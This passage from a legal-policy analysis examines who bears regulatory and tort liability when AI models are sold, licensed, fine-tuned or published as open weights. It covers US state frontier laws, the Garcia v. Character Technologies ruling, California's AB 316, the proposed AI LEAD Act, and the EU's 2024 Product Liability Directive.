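The chairmen's main recommendations are aimed at people and organisations within American reach. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). The government can enforce such a ban without the developer's help, by refusing a contract or inspecting a power company. But the ban would not apply to a private business outside those fields, or to a criminal with a downloaded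 copy.

### Publisher or modifier

The argument for holding the publisher responsible rests mainly on timing. The publisher decides whether the weights become public, and nobody can reverse that decision. Before publication, it can test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, filter the training data, or offer paid access first. An anonymous modifier will do none of this. Removing a model's refusals is also so cheap and common that a publisher should expect it.

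New York's legislators considered a similar rule. Under the New York State Senate's A print of the original RAISE Act, harm inflicted by another person would not have been attributed to the developer unless the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The publisher would not have been responsible for every crime involving its model, but it could not have avoided responsibility just because someone else committed the crime. The current Act does not contain this provision.

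Publishers can reply that this would make them responsible for people they cannot identify and changes they cannot prevent. A small developer might stop publishing, even if its model added almost nothing to the risk from models already available. Since the states can more easily penalise American developers than Chinese ones, strict duties might also lead American companies to use more Chinese models. These are good reasons to limit a publisher's duties to what it could reasonably have tested and foreseen at release, but not to excuse it from testing.

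The argument for holding the modifier responsible is that it chose the change and knows why. A modifier that runs the model commercially also has the logs and can withdraw its own version. Regulators may be able to compel the modifier to act when they cannot compel the original developer. Airbnb, for example, can test its customised Qwen models and switch them off, whereas an American regulator would struggle to make Alibaba do either.

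One objection to placing legal duties on modifiers is that those who cause the most concern are the least likely to comply. Someone who removes safeguards to plan an attack will not file a transparency report. The duties would also fall on huge numbers of people who make harmless changes, many of whom know little about how the original developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues propose a test based on what the modifier did to the safeguards. This would exempt most of these people, but the state would still have to find the modifiers it covers.

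The best way to divide responsibility is to require the publisher to test for hostile modification before release, and to require companies that sell access to altered copies to report incidents and stop serving dangerous versions. Those companies are much easier to find than anonymous modifiers, and unlike the publisher, they can see how people use their copies. Hosting platforms could have a narrower duty to remove a version after a regulator identifies a serious danger. These duties would not stop someone who alters and runs a copy privately. The only effective safeguards against that person are the ones the publisher builds into the model before release, and its decision whether to publish the weights at all.

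## Who pays for harm in the United States after a sale, licence or modification

In the United States, a person injured by a model normally sues under state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Tort liability does not depend on who counts as a frontier developer, so a company with no duties under the frontier laws may still have to pay damages. Several companies can be liable for the same injury.

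### What the frontier laws leave to the courts

The New York and Illinois frontier laws create no private right to sue, but they leave other remedies intact (in New York, sections 1427(2) and 1424). Section 1427(3) of the New York law lets a large frontier developer blame someone else for the harm, but any defendant, including a buyer or a small developer, can already make the same argument under ordinary law.

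California's SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Only whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits under the Act. An injured person can still sue under the state's general negligence rule, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

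A breach of a frontier law can still help a plaintiff. Many courts treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered. But the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and failing to do so rarely injures anyone. A developer's breach of its own safety framework is more useful evidence. If Lab promised to test every version for a certain danger and skipped the test, the plaintiff can use Lab's own document to show what a careful company would have done.

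### Negligence and foreseeable misuse

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car manufacturer owed this duty to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. A lab can likewise owe a duty to someone it has never dealt with.

Suppose Lab sells its model to Buyer, and Buyer licenses it to Tuner, which fine-tunes it on medical records. A hospital uses Tuner's version to write discharge letters. One letter gives the wrong dose, and the patient survives with permanent injuries. A court would judge each company on its own conduct:

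- Lab on its training and testing before the sale
- Buyer on its checks before licensing the model for medical use
- Tuner on its choice of data and its tests
- the hospital on whether a clinician should have read the letter.

When someone deliberately misuses a model, the defendant will argue that the wrongdoer alone caused the harm. That argument usually fails if the misuse was the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. But a defendant does not always have a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that the link between manufacturer and victim was too remote and ran through too many unknown people.

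A company that publishes its model's weights could rely on *Hamilton*, because it does not know who downloads them. But the plaintiffs in that case did not claim that the guns were defective, so a plaintiff who challenges a model's design, and not only its distribution, has a stronger case.

Selling a model can itself be negligent. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a supplier is liable if it hands something over to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. If Lab sells a model with dangerous abilities to a Buyer that has announced plans to remove the safeguards, this rule could apply even if Lab trained and tested the model carefully.

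### When a model counts as a product

Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 California case, most states have made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. But if the defect is in the design, many states require them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings the test close to negligence.

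Strict liability applies only to products, and courts do not usually treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, after two people relied on the book and became severely ill. The court treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be one too.

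The patient's case fits both sides of this distinction. The wrong dose looks like a wrong sentence in the encyclopedia. But the patient could instead challenge the design, arguing that Tuner sold a medical writing tool with no check on doses.

Strict liability is also limited to companies in the business of supplying the product. The Restatement's comments exclude bulk sales outside the usual course of business, such as the sale of a shop's whole stock. Lab could argue that the sale of all its rights to Buyer was a sale of this kind. That argument would not protect Lab from strict liability for copies it had already licensed to customers, or from negligence claims.

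### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a technology supplier can be liable for someone else's chatbot concerns Google and Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

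In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had built a language model called LaMDA at Google, but that Google refused to release it because of its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

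The licence came five months after Sewell died, so it could not have caused his death. The ruling on Google's liability depended on what Google had allegedly contributed earlier.

Under Florida law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participates in building the component into the finished product and this makes the product defective and causes the harm. The court said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The court held that these allegations were enough.

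The ruling suggests that Lab would not become a component supplier by publishing a research paper. Publishing weights is riskier, because anyone who builds a product on them uses Lab's model itself and not just a similar technique. Lab's exposure also grows if its engineers help a customer build the model into a product, which is unfortunate when that help makes the product safer. However, the court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat manufacturer that had only designed its seats in collaboration with Saturn, which was not enough to make it liable.

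The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to research by Google's employees on the dangers of its models. On substantial help, the court noted that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies, whereas Twitter, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2023, had offered terrorists only the service it offered everyone. A developer that gives one customer special support while knowing that the customer's product is harmful therefore runs more risk than one that sells the same access to everyone.

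The court treated the app as a product for claims about design choices, such as failing to confirm users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so defendants in other cases could raise this defence again.

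The court also let the negligence claim proceed. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. The control requirement matters after a sale because Lab can argue that it controlled nothing once it had delivered the model and deleted its copies. The patient can reply that Lab controlled the risk when it trained and tested the model and chose a buyer.

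Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

No jury decided whether that was true, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement included the founders and Google. According to Dawn, the agreement also covered cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and its terms were not public.

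The ruling does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the ruling partly to the judge's uncertainty about a new technology. Plaintiffs can still use it to show that a company can face trial over a chatbot it neither sold nor ran.

### Changes made after the model leaves its developer

A developer will often blame a later modification, and this defence is unusually strong in New York. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it may have foreseen the change, because the factory had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold.

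Removing a model's refusals resembles cutting the hole in the gate in *Robinson*, so Lab has a good defence to a design claim if the removal leads to harm. But the same court later limited the defence in two ways. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard the manufacturer had made removable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety device.

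The patient, or the victim of a criminal, could compare open weights to the forklift, since the publisher chose to release the model in a form that lets anyone remove the safeguards. Lab would answer that all weights can be altered and that no safer form of open release existed. But filtering dangerous documents out of the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did, may have been a safer option, at least for biological threats.

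California law is less favourable to manufacturers. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer avoids liability only if the modification was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Removing refusals is cheap and common, so Lab could hardly call it extraordinary. Ordinary fine-tuning is even easier to foresee, particularly if Lab sells it as a service.

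Lab must also show that the modification caused the injury. If Lab's original model gives the same wrong dose, Tuner's fine-tuning made no difference. The parties can test this by running both versions on the same prompts, if someone has kept the version Lab delivered.

Tuner is responsible for its own changes. It can also be strictly liable for a defect it inherited from Lab, because it sells the finished product. Lab may be able to meet its duty to warn users by warning Tuner that the model makes dosing errors. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can satisfy this duty by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. Lab could not safely rely on Tuner if it knew that Tuner was hiding the problem from hospitals.

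### Sellers who did not make the model

Not having trained the model protects Buyer less in tort than under the frontier laws. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable for a defect in a car that Ford had made. The court reasoned that the dealer might be the only company the injured person could realistically sue, and that it could press the manufacturer to make safer cars. By the same reasoning, if Lab's model is a product and Buyer sells access to it, Buyer is liable for defects that Lab created.

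If a company sells someone else's product as its own, the Restatement treats the company as if it had manufactured the product. Selling the model under a new brand therefore increases Buyer's exposure to liability in the United States, although it changes nothing under the state frontier laws.

Some states protect sellers that merely pass a product on. In Illinois, such a seller can usually leave the case once it has identified the manufacturer and the plaintiff has sued that manufacturer. It must stay if it helped to create the defect, knew about it or had significant control over the design. The court can also bring it back if the manufacturer cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. So if Lab has closed, Buyer may have to defend the claim in its place.

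A Buyer that runs the model only within its own business is not selling anything, so only negligence is likely to apply. The same is generally true of the hospital, because courts tend to treat hospitals as providing a service.

### Claims that follow the assets

Injury claims, like regulatory duties, stay with Lab after a share purchase and pass to Buyer if Lab merges into it. In a purchase of assets alone, Buyer normally inherits no claims against Lab, but most states recognise four exceptions:

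- **Assumption.** Buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the claims.
- **De facto merger.** The deal was a merger in substance, typically because Lab's owners received shares in Buyer and Lab then dissolved.
- **Mere continuation.** Buyer is really Lab under a new name, usually with the same owners.
- **Fraud.** The parties made the deal to escape Lab's creditors.

A cash sale to an unrelated investment firm fits none of these exceptions. California added a fifth in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A worker fell from a defective ladder whose manufacturer had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer made the same ladders under the same name with the same staff. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because the sale had effectively destroyed the worker's claim against the old company, the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries across its customers, and it was profiting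 from the old company's reputation.

New York, Illinois and Florida have rejected this product-line rule. Even in California, later courts have applied it only when the purchase itself contributed to the loss of the victim's remedy. If Lab stays in business with the money from the sale, an injured person can sue Lab without relying on *Ray*. The rule fits best if Buyer keeps the model's name, staff and customers while Lab distributes the proceeds to its shareholders and closes.

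The date of the harm matters here, and so does which copy of the model caused it.

| Harm | Lab's position | Buyer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Liable for its own conduct and products | Normally not liable, unless an exception applies |
| After the sale, from a copy Lab had already licensed | Liable for defects in that copy | Normally not liable, but *Ray* may apply in California |
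| After the sale, from a model Buyer runs or supplies | Possibly liable for defects that existed at the sale | Liable for its own negligence, and perhaps strictly liable if it supplies the model |

In the last case, the patient does not need successor liability, because Buyer is responsible for its own actions. Buyer may also acquire a duty to warn Lab's old customers. In *Schumacher v. Richards Shear* (1983), New York's highest court held that a company that had bought a machine manufacturer's business was not the manufacturer's successor, but might still have had to warn a customer whose machine it had offered to service. If Buyer takes over Lab's support contracts and then discovers a dangerous flaw, it should tell the hospitals that run older copies.

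Bankruptcy can change who pays, because a court can approve the sale of a failed laboratory's model "free and clear" of many earlier claims. Buyers will pay more for a model sold this way, which raises money for creditors. But people with claims must have had a fair chance to object. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the sale order in the General Motors bankruptcy did not protect the new company from certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect and had not properly notified the car owners.

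### When Buyer cannot pay

Suppose the patient proves negligence and a jury awards $10 million. Of that, $4 million is for economic losses, including $3 million in medical costs, and the other $6 million is for pain and other non-economic harm. Most of the fault is Buyer's, and the rest is Lab's, but Buyer has no money or insurance. How much the patient can collect from Lab depends on the state.

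| State | Rule | Lab pays if 30% at fault | Lab pays if 20% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All economic losses, plus its share of the rest | $5.8 million | $5.2 million |
| New York | The same, for a defendant at most 50% at fault | $5.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Illinois | Everything if at least 25% at fault; otherwise medical costs plus its share of the rest | $10 million | $4.4 million |
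| Florida | Its own share only | $3 million | $2 million |

These are the general rules, and each state has exceptions. In California, for instance, companies that supplied the same defective product can each owe the full amount under strict liability. But if the jury finds that Lab did nothing wrong and the model was not defective, the patient recovers nothing from Lab in any of these states, even if Buyer cannot pay.

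The patient might also pursue Buyer's owners, but courts rarely allow this. In *Garcia*, the Florida court said a plaintiff must show that the owners dominated the company, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose and caused injury by doing so. Owning all the shares is not enough. If Buyer moved its money to its owners to keep it from injured people, those people could ask a court to reverse the payments, but this would not help them if Buyer never had much money.

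A sale to a poor Buyer can leave a victim worse off than if Lab had kept the model. None of the three state frontier laws requires a developer or buyer to carry insurance.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date of this law, known as AB 316. In the example, the law covers Lab, Tuner, the hospital and a Buyer that runs the model.

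The law does not create a new claim, so the patient must still prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, as the California Legislature clarified when it amended *AB 316* (2025) on 2 September 2025. Lab can therefore argue that Tuner's fine-tuning caused the error, or that no reasonable developer could have foreseen it, but it cannot deny responsibility on the ground that the model acted on its own.

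Unforeseeable behaviour will be hard to distinguish from autonomous behaviour in AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A developer could use much the same evidence to argue either. Courts will probably allow evidence about what the developer could have known and tested, but exclude the claim that a model's independence is itself an excuse.

AB 316 does not list owning or selling a model, so it does not literally apply if Buyer purchases the model and licenses it to others without running or altering it. The omission probably matters little, because Buyer would still have to explain why the model's independence excuses the company that supplied it. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its practical effect depends on how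 many defendants would otherwise have won by arguing that the model acted independently, and few courts have accepted an argument like that.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. The main proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the question that divided the claims in *Garcia*.

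The bill would allow injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General to sue a developer in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and an unreasonably dangerous defect, which requires no proof of carelessness. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which American tort law often excludes when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged.

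Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for their own use or for others. Buyer would therefore become a developer by owning the model. This resembles New York's old transfer clause, but Buyer would not need to acquire every right to the model, and Lab would stay liable for the model it designed.

Fine-tuning under Lab's licence would not be a "substantial modification", because the bill limits that term to changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Tuner would probably still be a developer, because the bill's definition of "design" includes fine-tuning.

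The same definition would make it harder for companies that publish weights to avoid strict liability. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But if a publisher can reasonably anticipate that people will remove a model's refusals, the removal is not a substantial modification, so the exemption does not apply. The publisher could still argue that the published model was not defective.

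The bill calls a company that uses or operates an AI system a deployer. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must release it from the case if the developer is present and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. Airbnb, which runs Alibaba's Qwen models, might then be liable for defects that Alibaba created. It could seek repayment from Alibaba, but because the rule applies only when the developer cannot pay or a court cannot reach it, this right is worth little.

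The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before offering their systems there, to make them easier to sue. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. A company buying a model now could therefore become liable under a law that did not exist at the time of the sale.

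The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *S2937* still lists it as introduced. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

Members of Congress have made other proposals. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would create a federal duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether that override would reach AB 316, or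 even ordinary negligence claims, would depend on its exact wording.

### What contracts can change

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If Buyer indemnifies Lab against claims that arise after the sale, Lab can pass on the cost of a judgment, but the patient can still sue Lab. Suppose a court orders Lab to pay $8 million and Buyer has only $2 million. Lab must pay the patient the full $8 million and will recover at most $2 million from Buyer.

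An indemnity is therefore worth only what the company giving it can pay. If Buyer gives the indemnity, Lab can ask for a guarantee from Buyer's parent company or require Buyer to carry insurance. If Lab indemnifies Buyer for claims that arose before the sale, Buyer can hold back part of the price until the main risks have passed. The contract should also specify who controls the defence of a lawsuit and who pays when both companies are at fault.

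Warranties are promises about the model itself. Lab might promise that its test results are accurate, that it has disclosed every serious incident and that it has listed everyone who holds a copy. These promises are especially important for financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case under federal maritime law, the US Supreme Court held that a buyer cannot sue in tort when a product damages only itself, and most states have a similar rule. If Lab's model simply performs worse than Buyer expected, Buyer's remedy is under the contract.

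Open licences such as MIT and Apache, by contrast, supply the material "as is", without warranties, and disclaim liability for damages. This may stop Tuner from suing Lab over a bad model, if Tuner accepted the licence. It does not bind the patient, who never agreed to the licence. *Greenman* also established that a manufacturer cannot use the terms of its warranty to limit its strict liability to people its product injures.

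The AI LEAD Act would go further by making a contract term unenforceable if it unreasonably limited a developer's liability to a deployer. It is less clear whether this would affect an indemnity between Lab and Buyer, since an indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact. The A print of New York's original RAISE Act banned shifting liability more directly, but the version that passed did not include that ban.

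Handing over test records has consequences in court as well as under the frontier laws. Once Buyer has a report showing that the model makes dosing errors, it cannot credibly say it did not know about them. Refusing the records would not help, because a court asks what a careful company would have found out before putting the model into hospitals. Lab needs its own copy to show that it tested the model properly.

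Lab also has a reason to keep the model itself, although a sale contract normally requires it to delete its copies. Without the version it delivered, Lab may be unable to prove that a later change caused the harm. The parties can solve this by leaving a sealed copy with an independent custodian, who releases it only for a lawsuit or an investigation. They can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the hash can prove that a copy matches the original. Someone must still keep a copy, because the model cannot be recreated from the hash.

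These terms do not bind regulators. If Lab failed to report an incident before the sale, the attorney general can seek the penalty from Lab even if Buyer has promised to cover it. Courts may refuse to enforce that promise if it would let Lab avoid paying for deliberate wrongdoing.

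## Who pays for harm under the European Union's product liability rules

American courts still disagree about when a model counts as a product, but the EU has largely settled the question by statute. From 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software. An injured person must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

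The Directive covers software whether it is supplied on a device, through the cloud or by subscription, so it applies to paid access to a model as well as delivered copies. Its recitals exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code. A developer could therefore argue that a file of weights is only data until someone runs it, but that argument is weak once the model is part of a product, because a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible".

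Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer is harder to classify. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed a harmful health tip. A chatbot company could rely on that ruling, but the injured person would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a liable company owes the victim.

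### Which countries have adopted the rules

The Directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old law covered products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the wording to "after 8 December 2026". If a model was released in 2025 and someone downloads a copy in 2027, the Directive does not specify which law governs that copy.

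Each member state must write the rules into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 countries in August. Germany has since adopted its law, published on 27 October, and Austria has published a draft, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament.

| Stage | Countries |
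|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft published | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, as of August | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress, as of August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the other countries may have adopted laws since August. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot sue a company under the Directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private parties. National courts must still read their existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for its delay.

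### The liable parties in order

The Directive starts with the companies that made the product and adds others to give the victim someone to sue within the EU:

1. **The manufacturer** develops the product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name or trademark on it. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council text count providers of AI systems as manufacturers.
2. **The manufacturer of a defective component** is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the latter built the component in, or agreed to its inclusion, and the component made the product defective.
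3. **The importer** brings a product or component from outside the EU onto the EU market. It is liable in addition to the foreign manufacturer.
4. **The authorised representative** has a written mandate to act for a foreign manufacturer. It is liable on the same terms as the importer.
5. **A fulfilment service provider**, which stores, packs or ships goods for others, is liable only if the foreign manufacturer has neither an importer nor a representative in the EU.
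6. **A distributor** is liable if the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

The distributor's rule also covers online marketplaces that lead consumers to believe the marketplace is the seller. It probably does not cover a site that only hosts free model files. If nobody can pay, a member state may choose to compensate victims from a public or industry scheme.

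The AI Act requires many foreign model providers to appoint a representative in the EU, mainly to deal with the authorities. If that appointment also counts under the Directive, as its wording suggests, a small firm hired to keep documents could owe full damages for harm caused by a frontier model. The firm would need an indemnity and insurance before accepting the job.

Selling all rights to a model can make the buyer liable without releasing the seller. If Buyer relaunches Lab's model under Buyer's own name, Buyer is a manufacturer under the product liability rules, though its status under the AI Act is doubtful. Buyer is probably also a manufacturer if it keeps the old name, because it now owns the trademark. Lab stays liable for defects that existed while it controlled the model.

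### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law sometimes defines what is substantial, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. Where it sets no threshold, a modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
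- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

One recital suggests that a changed risk profile would be enough, but a recital cannot override the article, which requires both.

Retraining a general model to operate machinery would probably qualify, while training it to write in a company's house style would not. Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, but a careful developer will have foreseen the removal because it is cheap and common. Read literally, the rule would then excuse the modifier because the developer had done its assessment well. A court should read "foreseen" as covering changes that the manufacturer planned for, not every abuse that it feared.

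The other difficulty is deciding whether a modification is within the manufacturer's control, which it is if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. When Lab fine-tunes a model for a customer on Lab's own computers, the result is plainly within its control. An MIT licence also permits every change, so on a literal reading Lab would have consented to whatever strangers did with weights it published under one. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. An open licence goes further by expressly granting permission, but Lab knows nothing about the particular change and cannot stop it. Treating such a general permission as control would be too broad a reading of the term, though no court has yet decided the point.

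A company that modifies a model and sells it under its own name is a manufacturer whether or not the modification is substantial. The rule on substantial modification therefore matters most for companies that keep the original name.

The same principles apply to updates. If Lab's own update or the model's continued learning from use substantially changes the model, the law treats the result as a new product from that moment. This restarts the ten-year period after which victims normally lose their claims. It could also bring a model released before December 2026 under the new rules.

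### Defences and the division of loss

The defendant has to prove any defence it relies on.

| Defence | Who can use it | Difficulty for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| It did not put the product on the market or into service | Manufacturer or importer | Helps after a theft of unreleased weights, but not after publication by a business |
| The defect probably arose later | Any liable party | Fails if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control |
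| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time | Any liable party | Tests the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew |
| The defect comes from the finished product's design or its maker's instructions | Component manufacturer | Requires evidence about someone else's product |
| The defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect | Substantial modifier | A model rarely has separate parts |

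A manufacturer retains control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that sells access through an interface can seldom argue that a defect arose later. A publisher of weights may also retain control to the extent that it can offer a corrected version for download, but it is not responsible if a user fails to install the correction. If Lab hands over everything in a sale and deletes its copies, it can no longer supply updates, and Buyer is responsible for later defects.

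The scientific-knowledge defence will rarely excuse familiar faults such as invented facts. It might cover a dangerous ability that no test could have revealed, although under the recitals, manufacturers are responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Finland's bill omits this defence, while Germany and the Netherlands keep it.

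The modifier's defence suits cases where the defect lies in a part the modifier did not affect, such as a car whose brakes fail after a new owner replaces the radio. It is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and a small add-on set of weights works together with the original ones to produce each answer. As in an American case, the modifier can compare the original and modified models. If the original makes the same error just as often, the modifier can argue that its changes are unrelated to the defect. The victim could reply that the modifier sold the model under its own name and is therefore an ordinary manufacturer, which cannot use this defence.

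When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The victim's own carelessness can reduce what the companies owe, but a third party's contribution, such as a hacker's attack through a security flaw, does not.

The company that pays can seek repayment from the other liable companies under national law. A product manufacturer cannot seek it from the maker of a software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the component maker was a small enterprise, which under EU rules generally means fewer than 50 staff. Frontier developers are unlikely to be that small, but many modifiers are. Covington notes that the German and Slovak bills left this rule out and that the German government considered ordinary contract law sufficient.

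### Proof in technically complex cases

A victim who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court can order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form and must protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A breach of the AI Act can therefore also help an injured person prove a defect. Missing logs that the law required could establish one, but a missing copyright policy would not. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of such a defect.

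Another rule is particularly useful to victims suing AI companies. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the victim shows that the presumed fact is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and under them victims need not explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

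Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The Directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can use their wording.

Under the disclosure rule, either side can ask the other for evidence it needs, but the rule covers only the parties to the case and evidence at their disposal. A victim who sues only the seller of the finished product cannot use the rule to obtain the original developer's test results. If Lab has sold its model and given all its records to Buyer, a victim who sues only Lab may not get them either. Victims therefore often have good reason to sue every company in the chain.

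### Open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt, and so would a hobbyist who uploads a modified copy. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price, or requires users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

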